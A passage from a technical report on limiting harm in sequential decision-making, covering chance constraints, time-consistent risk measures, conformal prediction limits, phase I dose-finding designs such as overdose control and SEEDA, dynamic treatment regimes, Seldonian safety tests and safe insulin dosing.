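Testing then requires more data, because the Bonferroni correction applies to groups as it does to candidate policies. With twenty groups, each needs 117 event-free episodes, and the clinic would have to treat about 11,700 people to get that many from a group that makes up 1% of patients. Patients within a group also differ in risk, so a tenth of the frail patients could have a risk of 50% while the frail group as a whole met its limit.

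Some groups cannot meet the limit under any treatment. If very ill patients have a 6% risk even on standard doses, a uniform limit of 5% leaves the clinic no permissible policy for them. The clinic could instead limit how far treatment raises the risk above the lowest achievable level, say to three percentage points. This follows the principle of Chong and colleagues that constraints should apply only to the consequences of decisions. However, the clinic would then have to estimate the lowest achievable risk, which is harder than counting events.

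A clinic can also renew the limit at each decision, as Shen and colleagues do by limiting the risk over the next $T$ steps from every safe state. If a patient's marker rises on the fourth day, that patient's risk over the next $T$ days must then be at most 5%, whatever happens to other patients. But the risk accumulates over successive windows. If the risk is the full 5% in each of ten windows, the probability of an event is $1 - 0.95^{10}$, or about 40%. The limit also applies only from safe states, so it does not constrain treatment while a patient is in an unsafe one.

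For a course of fixed length, the window can be the whole remaining course. The 5% limit must then hold for the policy the clinic will actually follow, rather than a plan it will revise the next day, so a policy of ten high doses would break the limit on the first morning. Applying the limit again each day adds no restriction in the plain ten-dose example, because an event-free patient's remaining risk falls every day under a fixed plan. It does restrict treatment when a marker can raise the risk above 5% under every available dose. The clinic must then either avoid treatments that might lead to that situation or allow an exception in which the policy chooses the safest available dose.

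Correcting single actions is a similar remedy. Adaptive Chance-constrained Safeguards, described earlier, adjust each proposed action until the expected future risk is at most $\delta$. That expectation is an average over what may happen next. Suppose a marker will appear overnight in a tenth of patients and raise their risk to 32%, while the others stay at 2%. The expected risk of tonight's dose is then exactly 5%, which meets a 5% limit. By morning, one patient in ten has a risk of 32%, and there may be no dose that would reduce it. Doctors who override a recommendation may do better, since they can use information that the program lacks. But the policy in use then combines the program's decisions with the doctor's, and a certificate for the program alone no longer covers it.

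### Nested risk measures

Another approach replaces the event probability with a measure that gives extra weight to bad branches at every step. The starting point is a definition of time consistency for risk measures. Chow and Pavone (2015), in *Stochastic Optimal Control With Dynamic, Time-Consistent Risk Constraints*, state it as follows. If two cost sequences are identical until some future time, and from then on the first is no riskier than the second, then the first must be no riskier today. Ruszczyński proved that, under weak assumptions, every measure with this property has a nested form,

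$$\rho = Z_0 + \rho_0\big(Z_1 + \rho_1(Z_2 + \dots)\big),$$

where $Z_t$ is the cost at time $t$ and each $\rho_t$ assesses the next step from the present one.

Many common measures lack this property. Chow and Pavone describe a problem in which the average of the worst two thirds of outcomes is unacceptable at the start but acceptable in both states that can follow. They also show that a limit on variance can make a decision-maker seek losses. If the first stage has no cost, the policy incurs a larger one later, which makes the total the same in every case. Kim and Jang point out that a limit on a quantile is not time consistent either, unless the state includes the cost so far.

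The ordinary event probability does have the nested form, with an average at each step. The lottery example shows how little that achieves, so the one-step measures must put more weight on bad outcomes than an average does. Suppose each $\rho_t$ is the average over the worst half of what can happen next. At the last step, an event with probability $p$ then has a value of $2p$, as long as $p$ is at most one half. Compare a policy that gives every patient a 5% risk with the policy in the first row of the table, and suppose that the clinic learns of the trait in one step and the event may follow in the next. For the even policy, the value is 10%. For the uneven one, the values after the first step are 64% and 4%, and the worst half of patients contains all of the first group and four times as many from the second:

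$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.64 + 0.4 \times 0.04}{0.5} = 16\%.$$

A nested limit of 10% would permit the even policy and exclude the uneven one, although both harm 5% of patients.

The disadvantage is that the 10% limit no longer corresponds to any probability, so a regulator can't check it by counting events. The same limit also becomes stricter as the number of steps grows. In the ten-dose example, this measure doubles every daily risk. Ten standard doses have a value of 3.9%, and replacing one with a high dose raises it to 5.5%, so a nested limit of 5% permits no high doses.

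The computation is also harder. Chow and Pavone add the remaining risk limit to the state and solve the problem backwards, so the optimal policy depends on both the state and the remaining limit. At each step, the program chooses an action and a new limit for every possible next state. The current cost plus the nested value of these new limits must stay within the present limit. For large problems, this means optimizing over many limits at once, at every state and for every value of the remaining limit, which is continuous.

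### Limits on every trajectory

When a limit must hold on every trajectory, one patient's low risk cannot offset another's high risk in an average. The best-known method of this kind is *Sauté RL* (short for "safety augmented"), by Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022). It adds the remaining cost budget to the state, much as the constructions for chance constraints do, but replaces the reward with a large penalty once the budget is below zero, rather than penalizing the probability of an overrun. As the penalty approaches infinity, the best policy avoids overruns with probability one, if any policy can.

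No plan in the dosing example can meet such a limit on adverse events, but a clinic can enforce a limit on quantities it controls. Suppose a standard dose counts as one unit and a high dose as two, and no patient may receive more than 13 units in ten days. Every course then contains at most three high doses.

Such a cap deals with two of the problems above. The policy can no longer use a coin toss to give some patients ten high doses, and the same limit on the total still applies to a patient who bleeds on the second day. The other two problems remain, because the same 13 units are more dangerous for a frail patient or for one whose marker has risen. The cap also prevents the clinic from giving more to patients who would tolerate it. Its value depends on how closely the capped quantity tracks harm.

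Training with a finite penalty weakens the guarantee, because the policy may overrun the budget if the expected penalty is smaller than the extra reward. A very large penalty avoids this but can make learning unstable, since a rare overrun then dominates the total. *Enhancing Safe Exploration Using Safety State Augmentation* (Sootla et al., 2022) introduces a successor called Simmer, which changes the budget gradually during training. In the paper's experiments, this improved safety while the policy was still learning.

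### What data can establish about one patient

Checking any limit on conditional risk requires evidence about individual patients. A clinic can estimate average risk by counting adverse events across patients, but it cannot estimate one patient's risk this way because no two patients are identical. Results in conformal prediction establish how much a method can guarantee about conditional risk without assumptions about the population.

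Conformal prediction puts a margin of error around the output of any predictive model. To predict a patient's peak drug concentration, for example, a clinic compares the model's predictions with the true values for patients it did not use for training. It finds a margin that covers about 95% of the errors and adds that margin on both sides of each new prediction. This range contains the true value for a new patient with probability at least 95%. The only assumption is that new and past patients are exchangeable, meaning that the order in which they arrived carries no information. Like a limit per episode, this guarantee is marginal, so it holds on average over patients. If a tenth of patients are frail, the guarantee can hold even when the ranges are right for 99% of robust patients and only 59% of frail ones.

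In *Conditional Validity of Inductive Conformal Predictors*, Vovk (2012) considered the stronger requirement that the range be right 95% of the time for every possible set of patient measurements. If the measurements are continuous, so that no exact combination ever recurs, a method that guarantees this for all populations must return infinitely wide ranges much of the time, however much data it has.

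In *The Limits of Distribution-Free Conditional Predictive Inference*, Barber, Candès and colleagues (2021) considered a compromise that requires 95% coverage within every group containing at least a minimum share of patients, such as a tenth. A crude way to achieve this is to make the ranges wrong for at most 0.5% of all patients, because they are then wrong for at most 5% of any tenth. Barber and colleagues proved that no method can do substantially better without assumptions about the population.

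The crude method has an exact counterpart for adverse events. By the inequality at the start of this section, a marginal limit of 0.5% guarantees a risk of at most 5% in every group that makes up at least a tenth of the population, including groups nobody has thought of. Certifying the 0.5% limit at 95% confidence takes 598 event-free episodes. In the dosing example, however, no plan meets this limit, because even ten standard doses have a risk of 2.0%.

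Event counts cannot determine an individual patient's risk. Suppose that in one population every patient has a 3% risk of a bleed. In a second population, the exact measurements determine the outcome, so that a scattered 3% of possible measurements always lead to a bleed and the rest never do. If no measurements recur, records from the two populations look the same, with about 3% of patients bleeding in no visible pattern. Now suppose a method must give every patient an upper bound on his or her risk that is correct with 95% confidence. In the second population, it must give the patients who are certain to bleed a bound of 100% at least 95% of the time. The method cannot identify these patients or distinguish the two populations, so it must give nearly everyone a bound of 100% in both.

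Clinics can avoid this result because the second population is medically absurd. They assume that patients with similar kidney function and weight have similar risks, or they fit a model in which risk rises smoothly with age. These assumptions make useful estimates for individuals possible, but the estimates are only as good as the assumptions, which the records cannot fully test. Without such assumptions, a clinic can still give guarantees for a short list of groups that it names in advance, if each group is large enough to test.

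### The case for a marginal limit

The marginal limit is still useful because a hospital or regulator can check it by counting adverse events in a fixed number of episodes. They do not need the policy's code, a model of how patients differ, or agreement about which traits matter. If the marginal risk is above 5%, the policy also fails any promise to keep every group's risk at or below 5%, because at least one group must be above that level however the clinic divides its patients.

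A patient also has no single true risk. The same person's risk may be 5% as a member of the population, 6.6% as a frail patient and 32% after a blood test. With enough information, it might approach 0% or 100%. A promise to keep "this patient's risk" below 5% is therefore incomplete until the clinic says which information it uses, and dividing patients more finely always produces some with a higher risk. The marginal limit avoids this problem by using only the fact that the patient belongs to the population.

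The doctor's original statement is true at that level of information, and it matters for some decisions. A person choosing a hospital, or a health authority deciding whether to license a dosing program, has to judge the policy before knowing which patients will have the marker, so 5% is the right number for them. The 5% limit also controls the expected number of patients harmed, which a set of separate limits may allow to rise, as in Haviv's example.

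A marginal limit, which averages over all patients, soon becomes outdated because a clinic knows a patient's age, weight and kidney function before the first dose and usually has good reason to think they affect the risk. Quoting a 5% risk to a patient whose records already indicate 32% would be hard to defend. The clinic can keep the marginal limit and add separately tested limits for the few groups that doctors already treat differently, such as patients with poor kidney function.

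## Toxicity limits in dose-finding trials and treatment rules

The clinic in the dosing example already has a standard dose whose risk it roughly knows. Doctors testing a new cancer drug in people for the first time have no such dose, so they must limit harm while learning how harmful each dose is. The best-known limit for such trials is on the chance that a dose is too high, rather than on the patient's own risk.

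### The maximum tolerated dose

A phase I trial is the first test of a drug in humans. With conventional cancer drugs, which kill dividing cells, doctors assume that a higher dose both works better and harms more patients, so they look for the highest dose whose harm is acceptable. They record whether each patient has a dose-limiting toxicity, a side effect severe enough to count against the dose, within a fixed period. The maximum tolerated dose $\gamma$ is the dose at which the probability of such a toxicity equals a target $\theta$:

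$$\mathbb{P}(\text{toxicity} \mid \text{dose} = \gamma) = \theta.$$

Here, an episode is one patient's treatment during that period, the adverse event is the toxicity, and $\theta$ replaces the tolerance $\delta$. The target $\theta$ is much higher than 5%, and *A hybrid design for dose‐finding oncology clinical trials* gives 30% as an example. Participants usually have advanced cancer and have often exhausted all other treatments, according to *Learning for Dose Allocation in Adaptive Clinical Trials with Safety Constraints* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2020). The target also differs from a tolerance because doctors try to reach it. Most responses to treatment occur at 80% to 120% of the maximum tolerated dose, according to *A hybrid design for dose‐finding oncology clinical trials*, so a dose that is too low may make a useful drug fail in later trials.

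The traditional procedure, the 3+3 design, treats three patients at a dose. If none has a toxicity, the next three get a higher dose. If one patient does, three more get the same dose, and the trial moves up only if none of them has a toxicity. Two or more toxicities at a dose end the escalation. These rules are the same for every target toxicity probability. At a dose with a true toxicity probability of one third, the trial moves up 43% of the time.

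### Escalation with overdose control

In *Cancer Phase I Clinical Trials* (1998), Babb, Rogatko and Zacks proposed using a statistical model to choose each dose. *Incoherent dose-escalation in phase I trials using the escalation with overdose control approach* (Wheeler, 2016) explains the method with their trial of fluorouracil. Doses in the trial ranged from 140 to 425 mg per square metre of body surface, and the target probability of dose-limiting toxicity, $\theta$, was one third.

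The model assumes that the probability of toxicity rises with the dose along an S-shaped logistic curve. Two unknown numbers determine the curve, namely the maximum tolerated dose $\gamma$ and the toxicity probability at the lowest dose. Before the trial, every value of $\gamma$ between 140 and 425 counts as equally likely, and so does every toxicity probability at the lowest dose between 0 and $\theta$. The trial then proceeds as follows:

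1. Give the first patient the lowest dose, and suspend the trial if that patient has a toxicity.
2. Use Bayes' theorem to update the probabilities of the two unknowns, given all outcomes so far.
3. Give the next patient the highest dose whose probability of exceeding $\gamma$ is at most $\alpha$, the feasibility bound.
4. Repeat from step 2.

Babb and his co-authors set $\alpha$ to 25%, which amounts to treating an overdose as three times as bad as an underdose of the same size. If the first patient has no toxicity at 140, the doctors learn about the risk at that dose but not about $\gamma$, which is still equally likely to lie anywhere in the range. The second patient therefore gets the dose a quarter of the way up the range, 211. In a trial Wheeler simulated, the following patients got 243, 261, 276 and so on, up to 336 for patient 11. That patient had the first toxicity, and the next dose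 fell to 320.

### What the 25% limits

The feasibility bound resembles the confidence error $\zeta$ because it caps the probability that a dose exceeds the toxicity limit $\theta$, rather than the patient's own risk of toxicity. The patient's risk depends on where the dose lies on the true curve. Wheeler simulated outcomes from a curve with a toxicity probability of 8% at a dose of 140 and one third at 300, which gives the risks in the last column.

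| Patient | Dose | Probability, given the data, that the dose is too high | True probability of toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 211 | 25% | 16% |
| 7 | 300 | 25% | 33% |
| 11 | 336 | 25% | 43% |
| 40 | 214 | 25% | 16% |

Lowering $\alpha$ to 1% would make the dose rise more slowly, but it would not keep toxicity rare. As the data narrow down $\gamma$, the dose that is 99% certain to be below $\gamma$ approaches it, so after enough patients the risk would still be close to one third.

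The bound also applies to the whole trial. *GUIP1*, which describes software for such trials, states it as a limit on the expected proportion of patients who receive more than the maximum tolerated dose. This expectation averages over all values of $\gamma$ that the doctors considered possible beforehand. If the true value were 200, the second patient's dose of 211 would certainly be an overdose.

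In the simulated trial, nine of the 40 doses were above 300, close to the intended quarter, but 17 of the 40 patients had a toxicity. The true curve implies about ten toxicities at these doses, so 17 was bad luck, but even ten would be a quarter of the patients. Doctors can add a separate stopping rule. *Systematic comparison of the statistical operating characteristics of various Phase I oncology* gives the example of ending the trial after three toxicities in a row, which would have stopped the simulated trial at patient 22.

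Later trials have used the same 25% limit. *Ezabenlimab (BI 754091), an anti-PD-1 antibody, in patients with advanced solid tumours* defines the maximum tolerated dose as the highest one with less than a 25% risk that its true toxicity rate is above 33%. If every toxicity rate is equally likely beforehand and other doses provide no information, three patients without a toxicity are enough to meet this limit, because they reduce the risk to 20%. By comparison, certifying a 5% limit at 95% confidence took 59 event-free episodes. The ezabenlimab trial used toxicities from the first three weeks to set the maximum tolerated dose but counted those from all treatment cycles when it chose the dose for further studies. This partly addresses harm that appears after an episode ends.

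Some trials raise the bound during the trial, usually towards 50%, so that later patients are not underdosed. With a fixed bound, a toxicity never leads to a higher dose for the next patient. Wheeler proves that it can when the bound rises, and the increase need not be large. In his simulations with the fluorouracil settings, a bound of 32% was enough on average for this to happen by patient 40. With strong prior assumptions, 30% was enough by patient 10. Actual trials have raised the bound in steps of four or five percentage points. He recommends raising it only when patients have had no toxicities. *Toxicity‐dependent feasibility bounds for the escalation with overdose control approach* (Wheeler, Sweeting and Mander, 2017) develops bounds that depend on the toxicities observed.

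### The continual reassessment method

Overdose control was a response to the continual reassessment method, which O'Quigley and colleagues introduced in 1990. The earlier method also updates a model after each patient or group, but it then assigns the dose whose estimated toxicity is closest to $\theta$, so it treats an estimate three percentage points above the target the same as one three points below. *A Brief Overview of Adaptive Designs for Phase I Cancer Trials* presents overdose control as a way to expose fewer patients to toxic doses. With a feasibility bound of 50%, overdose control would also weigh overdosing and underdosing equally, because each dose it assigned would be as likely to be above $\gamma$ as below it.

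Neither method limits a patient's risk to less than $\theta$ once the dose is known. The methods differ mainly in how patients fare before then.

*Regulatory Expectations for Bayesian Methods in Drug and Biologic Clinical Trials* (2026), which discusses draft guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration, calls phase I trials the most successful application of Bayesian methods to date. It also covers designs that replace repeated model fitting with a table that doctors can read in advance. One such design, the Bayesian optimal interval design, compares the share of patients with a toxicity at the current dose with two fixed boundaries, usually about 24% and 36% for a target of 30%. The dose is raised if the share is at or below the lower boundary and reduced if it is at or above the upper one.

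### Bandit designs with a toxicity limit

A bandit problem is a reinforcement-learning problem in which each decision is separate, so today's choice does not affect tomorrow's state. A dose-finding trial fits this form if each patient gets one dose. Shen and colleagues use it to pursue benefit as well as safety. Let $X_t$ be 1 if the drug works for patient $t$ and $Y_t$ be 1 if the patient has a toxicity. With $n$ patients, they want the largest expected number of successes, subject to

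$$\mathbb{P}\Big(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} Y_t \le \theta\Big) \ge 1 - \delta.$$

Their $\delta$ limits the probability that the trial's average toxicity is too high, not any patient's risk of harm. Their algorithm, SEEDA, first gives every dose once. It then fits a toxicity curve with one unknown parameter, excludes doses that, allowing for error, may be above the limit, and picks the remaining dose with the highest optimistic estimate of benefit. They prove that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the average toxicity probability of the assigned doses exceeds $\theta$ by at most a small error term. They also bound the expected number of patients given a dose above the limit, and this bound does not grow with the size of the trial.

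The main simulation used six doses, with toxicity probabilities of 1%, 5%, 15%, 20%, 45% and 60%, and a toxicity limit of 35%. The benefit stopped rising at the third dose, and a variant called SEEDA-Plateau assumes such a plateau. The average toxicity in the table follows from the share of patients given each dose.

| Design | Patients given a dose above the limit | Average toxicity | Trials that recommended a dose above the limit |
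|---|---|---|---|
| 3+3 | 23% | 20% | 68% |
| Continual reassessment | 63% | 36% | 66% |
| Thompson sampling, with no toxicity limit during the trial | 46% | 32% | 8% |
| SEEDA | 17% | 20% | 4% |
| SEEDA-Plateau | 16% | 20% | 0% |

Thompson sampling, a standard bandit method, gave nearly half the patients an unsafe dose, yet its average toxicity was below 35% because patients on weak doses offset those on toxic ones. A 35% limit on average toxicity would therefore accept it. SEEDA did much better because it excluded doses one at a time, which the average limit alone did not require.

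The comparison with continual reassessment is not entirely fair. That method aims for the dose whose toxicity probability is closest to 35%, so it worked as intended when it recommended the fifth dose, at 45%, over a dose at 20%, but the comparison counted this as an error. The simulated trials also had 900 patients, while real phase I trials are often very small, and the comparison did not include overdose control.

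SEEDA's first step would be hard to defend in a hospital, since it works up to the highest dose even if patients on lower doses have had toxicities. In two further tests, which used real data on benefit and simulated toxicity, SEEDA gave each of the two unsafe doses to 0.33% of patients. That matches one group out of 300, the size of the main simulation, so SEEDA probably gave these doses only in the first step.

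### What recent work adds

A yes-or-no indicator of toxicity ignores severity, and recent designs try to use more of what doctors observe. Tighiouart and Rogatko (2024), in *Dose Finding in Oncology Trials Guided by Ordinal Toxicity Grades*, extend overdose control so that a moderate side effect leads to a smaller dose increase than a mild one. *Learning the Maximum Tolerated Dose for Continuous Toxicity via Monotone Bayesian Trees* (2026) measures toxicity on a continuous scale, formulates dose selection as a reinforcement-learning problem, and provides a rollout algorithm that compares doses by simulating how the trial might continue. The study relies on simulated trials and previously reported measurements, and enrolled no participants.

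*LORDs* (2025) proposes designs that assess benefit and toxicity together, because escalating doses based on toxicity alone may not be appropriate when a higher dose is not necessarily more effective.

Trials often assign treatments partly at random, because doctors who can predict the next assignment may influence which patients enrol, even unintentionally. *Randomized Adaptive Sequential Allocation and the Limits of Bounded Exposure to Inferior Treatments* (Kundu, Dey and Biswas, 2026) studies rules that favor whichever of two treatments looks better so far. If the degree of randomness stays fixed, the worse treatment keeps receiving a constant share of patients, however much data the trial collects. For one common rule that share is $\Phi(-\Delta/c)$, where $\Delta$ is the true difference between the treatments, $c$ is the degree of randomness and $\Phi$ is the normal distribution function.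 When $\Delta = c$, the share is 16%, or about 160 patients in a trial of 1,000. Reducing the randomness as evidence accumulates can make the number of patients given the worse treatment grow more slowly than the trial. The result concerns less effective treatments, but the same calculation would apply to a toxic treatment that a trial never fully excludes.

### Limits at each stage and over the course

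Many patients need a series of treatment decisions. A dynamic treatment regime is a sequence of rules that adapt treatment to a patient's changing condition (Wang and Tom, 2026, *A Tutorial on Optimal Dynamic Treatment Regimes*). It is a policy in the sense used here, though statisticians usually learn these regimes from existing data and for only a few stages.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Optimal Dynamic Treatment Regimens Subject to Stagewise Risk Controls*, set a separate limit on risk at each stage. They were motivated by chronic diseases such as type 2 diabetes, where aggressive treatment tends to work better but raises the risk of acute adverse events. Working backwards from the last stage, they find the best rule for each stage within its risk limit, assuming that patients will follow the later rules. They treat each stage as a classification problem and use a weighted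 support vector machine to assign patients to treatments.

Kim and Jang explain that this is possible only if the risk at each stage depends on the most recent treatment alone. Bleeding risk in the ten-dose example meets this condition, but the risk from a drug that builds up in the body does not. The condition also excludes limits on a running count, such as the number of costly treatments so far.

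A companion paper by the same four researchers, *Controlling Cumulative Adverse Risk in Learning Optimal Dynamic Treatment Regimens* (2024), limits the expected total risk instead. Suppose a course has two stages, and intensive treatment raises the risk of an adverse event from 1% to 5% at each. A limit of 3% per stage allows half the patients to have intensive treatment at each stage. A limit of 6% on the total also allows doctors to treat everyone intensively in the second stage only, which is better if most of the benefit comes then. That regime would break the second stage's 3% limit, although any regime that meets both stage limits also meets the limit on the total.

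Total risk is harder to limit because the risk allowed at one stage depends on how much the later rules will use. Kim and Jang report that the companion paper uses a Lagrangian to make the backward method possible again. They also describe a 2018 study of opioid dosing for chronic pain, led by Laber, that limits the expected harm over the whole course of treatment. The study varies the limit to plot a curve of benefit against risk, and a doctor picks a tolerable point on it.

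All three are limits on averages over patients. The sum of the stage limits bounds the probability of at least one event if each stage's risk is the average of an indicator cost, but not if the risk is a harm score.

Feng, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Average Value Function in Precision Medicine*, maximize a probability over the whole course of treatment rather than limit one. In their example, a study of weekly text messages that might prevent low mood in medical interns, this is the probability that an intern's good mood lasts long enough in every week. If each week's result depends only on that week's state and message, and earlier results do not otherwise predict the next state, the probability is the average of a product with one factor per week. They replace the product with a sum of logarithms, which gives a lower bound and can be handled by standard algorithms.

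Maximizing the average logarithm of the success probability instead of the average probability can change which policy is best. Suppose one policy gives every intern an 81% chance of success, while another gives half of them 100% and the other half 64%, depending on how their state develops. The second has the higher average, 82%, but the first has the higher average logarithm. The logarithmic objective thus favors spreading risk evenly, which the original objective does not. Both objectives have the same best policy when the current state and action fully determine the next state.

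### Choosing among complete strategies

Kim and Jang limit the probability that a patient's total cost exceeds a budget. They estimate the whole distribution of total cost for each strategy on a finite list, discard every strategy whose estimated probability of exceeding the budget is above $\delta$, and choose the remaining strategy with the best estimated outcome.

Their guarantee allows for sampling error. If the list contains $|G|$ strategies and each cost distribution comes from $n$ independent samples, then with probability at least $1-\zeta$, every strategy that passes has a true overrun probability of at most

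$$\delta + s, \qquad s = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2|G|/\zeta)}{2n}}.$$

With 17 strategies, 349 people and $\zeta = 5\%$, $s$ is about 10 percentage points, so a tolerance of 20% guarantees only that the probability of an adverse event is at most about 30%. Reducing $s$ to one point would take nearly 33,000 people. Adding strategies increases $s$ only slightly, because $s$ depends on their number only through the logarithm. A second result bounds the loss of outcome relative to the best strategy that meets the stricter tolerance $\delta - s$. No such bound could hold relative to a strategy exactly at $\delta$, because that strategy may fail the test by chance.

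Kim and Jang tested the rule in three clinical simulations, a simulation of engine maintenance and data from a real trial. The clinical simulations were:

- a sepsis simulator with 720 states and eight actions, in which the outcome is survival
- a model of tumor growth under chemotherapy and radiotherapy, in which success means a small enough final tumor
- 3,000 real intensive-care records of up to 24 hours, combined with a synthetic survival outcome.

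All three limit the number of treatments or doses a patient receives. Exceeding the limit means that a patient had more treatment than planned, which may or may not lead to injury.

The comparison rule limited only the estimated average cost. In the sepsis simulator with a budget of 12, it picked strategies that exceeded the budget in 42.7% of episodes. The chance constraint, with a tolerance of 20%, picked strategies that exceeded it in 12.6%. Across all budgets tested, the overrun rate rose from 20.5% to 47.7% under the average-cost rule but never went above 20% under the chance constraint. A limit of 20% on the conditional value at risk was stricter still, with an overrun rate in sepsis of about 2%, compared with nearly 10% for the chance constraint.

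The chance constraint lowered survival by 26.6 percentage points relative to the best strategy whose average cost met the budget of 12, while the average-cost rule lowered it by at most 3.5 points. Compared with the average-cost rule, the chance constraint prevented about 30 overruns per hundred patients but led to at least 23 more deaths. At a tolerance of 5%, its survival loss rose to 42 points. A clinic would accept such a trade-off only if exceeding the budget were almost as bad as dying, so the result is mainly a warning against limiting treatment when the real concern is harm.

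The next table shows results averaged over budgets, with random errors of 15% added to the estimates and a tolerance of 20%. The first figure in each cell is the share of recommendations whose true average cost exceeds the budget, and the second is the loss of outcome in percentage points.

| Simulation | Limit on average cost | Chance constraint |
|---|---|---|
| Sepsis | 8.0%, 2.5 | 0.00%, 16.9 |
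| Tumor growth | 15.2%, 0.5 | 0.02%, 11.1 |
| Intensive-care records | 7.3%, 3.5 | 0.00%, 14.9 |

The near-zero rates concern averages, so they do not show that almost no patient exceeds the budget. Under the chance constraint, the overrun probability averaged over repeated runs was within the tolerance in all 520 combinations of simulation, budget and tolerance in which the rule made a recommendation. In some settings, however, up to 47.9% of individual recommendations had an overrun probability above the stated tolerance. At most 0.40% exceeded the guaranteed ceiling of $\delta + s$.

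The real data came from a trial of Drink Less, an app to help people cut down on alcohol. The app randomly sent or withheld a notification each day. The cost was the number of notifications, and the outcome was whether people used the app within the next hour. With a budget of 15 notifications, the estimated overrun probability was 11.5% under the chance constraint and 14.9% under the average-cost rule, and app use was nearly the same. Both figures are below 20%, so the main gain was consistency. Across resamples of the participants, the estimate had a standard deviation of 1.0 points under the chance constraint and 8.1 points under the average-cost rule.

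### Dependence on causal assumptions

In the app trial, the researchers knew the probability of each notification because the trial's designers had set it. Hospital records do not give the probability of each treatment. Kim and Jang need three assumptions to estimate what an untried strategy would have done. First, doctors' choices must depend only on the recorded history, apart from factors unrelated to how patients would fare. Second, every treatment a strategy calls for must have had some chance of being given in the same circumstances. Third, where the recorded treatment matches the strategy, the patient's recorded course must be the one the strategy would have produced. Kim and Jang acknowledge that they cannot test the first assumption from the records alone.

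The guarantee covers sampling error in the cost distributions, not error from a wrong model. In the simulation with intensive-care records, a simple regression underestimated cost by only 5.3% on average, but its errors for individual strategies ranged from −28% to +79%. For 16 of the 25 strategies, the error in the cost distribution was larger than $s$. The rule then chose strategies with overrun probabilities of up to 32.4% against a tolerance of 20%, and between 11.7% and 15.0% of its recommendations had an average cost above the budget. Adding more records did not remove these errors, because they came from the model.

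Kim and Jang also deliberately lowered all cost estimates in the sepsis simulator. With a 10% underestimate, no recommendation had a true average cost above the budget. The share above the budget was 0.7% with a 30% underestimate, 9.2% with 40%, and 33.1% with 50%. Records can produce such underestimates because sicker patients receive more treatment. But the regression's small average error shows that a clinic cannot rely on checking the overall bias. The clinic has to check the cost distribution of each strategy, which is difficult for strategies that doctors have rarely followed.

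The method also chooses a strategy at the start of treatment and does not choose again as a patient uses up the budget. Kim and Jang describe the tolerance as set "at the level of policy, not of the individual case". A patient who has used most of the budget may therefore have a much higher probability of exceeding it than the clinic accepted.

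## Limits on harm in insulin and intensive-care dosing

People with type 1 diabetes produce too little insulin, so they inject it or wear a pump that delivers it. Too small a dose leaves blood glucose high, which damages the body over years, while too large a dose can lower glucose within hours and cause confusion, coma or death. Doctors usually aim for 70 to 180 mg/dL and call a level below 70 hypoglycemia.

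Insulin dosing seems well suited to a limit per episode, with a day as the episode and hypoglycemia as the adverse event. But most studies report time below range, the share of time that glucose is below 70 mg/dL. An average of 3.8% could mean that glucose is low for 55 minutes every day, or all day on 3.8% of days, so the share of days with an event can be anything from 3.8% to 100%.

The simulated experiments below all use the UVA/Padova model of diabetes or a descendant of it. Its equations describe how meals and insulin change glucose, with parameters that differ between virtual patients. Simglucose, an open-source version, has 30 virtual patients: ten adults, ten adolescents and ten children.

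### The Seldonian safety test

Thomas and colleagues introduced Seldonian algorithms in *Preventing Undesirable Behavior of Intelligent Machines* (2019). The user describes the unwanted behaviour as a quantity $g(\pi)$ that must not be positive for the returned policy $\pi$, and chooses a confidence error $\zeta$. The algorithm then works as follows:

1. Split the available data into two parts.
2. On the first part, search for the policy with the highest estimated reward among those that seem likely to pass the test in step 3. This is candidate selection.
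3. On the second part, calculate an upper bound on $g(\pi)$ that holds with confidence $1-\zeta$. This is the safety test.
4. Return the policy if the bound is at most zero. Otherwise, return "No Solution Found".

The search in step 2 can overfit without weakening the guarantee, because the second part of the data tests only one candidate. The search must account for the size of that second part, or it would keep selecting policies that look barely safe and then fail the test. If the bound is valid, the algorithm returns an unsafe policy with probability at most $\zeta$. Some versions use Student's t-test, so their confidence level is approximate.

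A clinic could use this method for a limit per episode by setting $g(\pi) = \mathbb{P}(A) - \delta$. The diabetes application uses a different $g$. The Seldonian Toolkit's *Example*, a tutorial for a software library that implements the method, treats one day as an episode. Each day has a single action, the choice of two settings for the calculator that determines the insulin dose before a meal:

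$$\text{dose} = \frac{\text{carbohydrate in the meal}}{CR} + \frac{\text{glucose} - \text{target glucose}}{CF}.$$

With $CR = 10$, $CF = 20$ and a target of 108 mg/dL, someone with a glucose level of 148 who is about to eat 60 grams of carbohydrate injects 6 + 2 = 8 units. Lowering $CR$ to 5 raises the dose to 14 units.

A doctor proposes a range for each setting, and the initial policy draws each day's values at random from these ranges. The algorithm looks for a smaller region, a third of the original area, that controls glucose better. Its safety constraint requires the average penalty for low glucose to be no worse than under the doctor's ranges. The penalty grows with the fifth power of the distance below 108 mg/dL, so a minute at 54 counts nearly six times as much as a minute at 70. Unlike an indicator cost, this penalty reflects severity, but limiting its average does not cap the share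 of days with hypoglycemia at any chosen level.

A limit relative to an existing policy also allows whatever harm that policy causes. In the tutorial, the average daily penalty under the doctor's ranges is 5.4, compared with 29 for a constant glucose level of 36 mg/dL, the simulation's minimum. By this measure, the initial policy is as bad as spending 19% of every day at that level. Some of the penalty may come from high glucose, because the simulation also stops when glucose exceeds 350 mg/dL and gives the rest of the day the worst possible score. Even so, a new policy could pass the safety test and still be dangerous.

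The Seldonian Toolkit used a single virtual adult, chosen because this patient's glucose was less volatile than others'. For many of the other virtual patients, glucose left the permitted range within hours under every reasonable setting. The algorithm learned from 2,500 simulated days, which would take almost seven years to collect from a real patient. It used importance weighting to evaluate new regions. When the regions could be any size, it chose one so small that it contained only a few days of data, and fixing the size solved this problem.

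### Expanding a set of safe doses

Demirel, Celik and Tekin (2022), in *ESCADA*, treat each meal as a separate decision. They prove that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, all recommended doses keep the patient's glucose response between 70 and 180. Their $\delta$ is a confidence error, written $\zeta$ in this report.

The algorithm starts with doses already known to be safe for a given meal. It fits a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives a confidence interval for glucose after each dose, and assumes a limit on how much glucose can change per unit of insulin. Suppose the interval after 5 units is 120 to 140 mg/dL, and one unit more or less changes glucose by at most 20. Any dose between 3 and 7 units then leaves glucose between 80 and 180, so the algorithm can add these doses to the safe set. Each new measurement may narrow the intervals and let the algorithm add more doses.

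The algorithm gives the safe dose whose predicted result is closest to the target of 112.5 mg/dL, choosing only from doses whose intervals include the target. If no safe dose has such an interval, it tries the one with the widest interval, from which it can learn the most.

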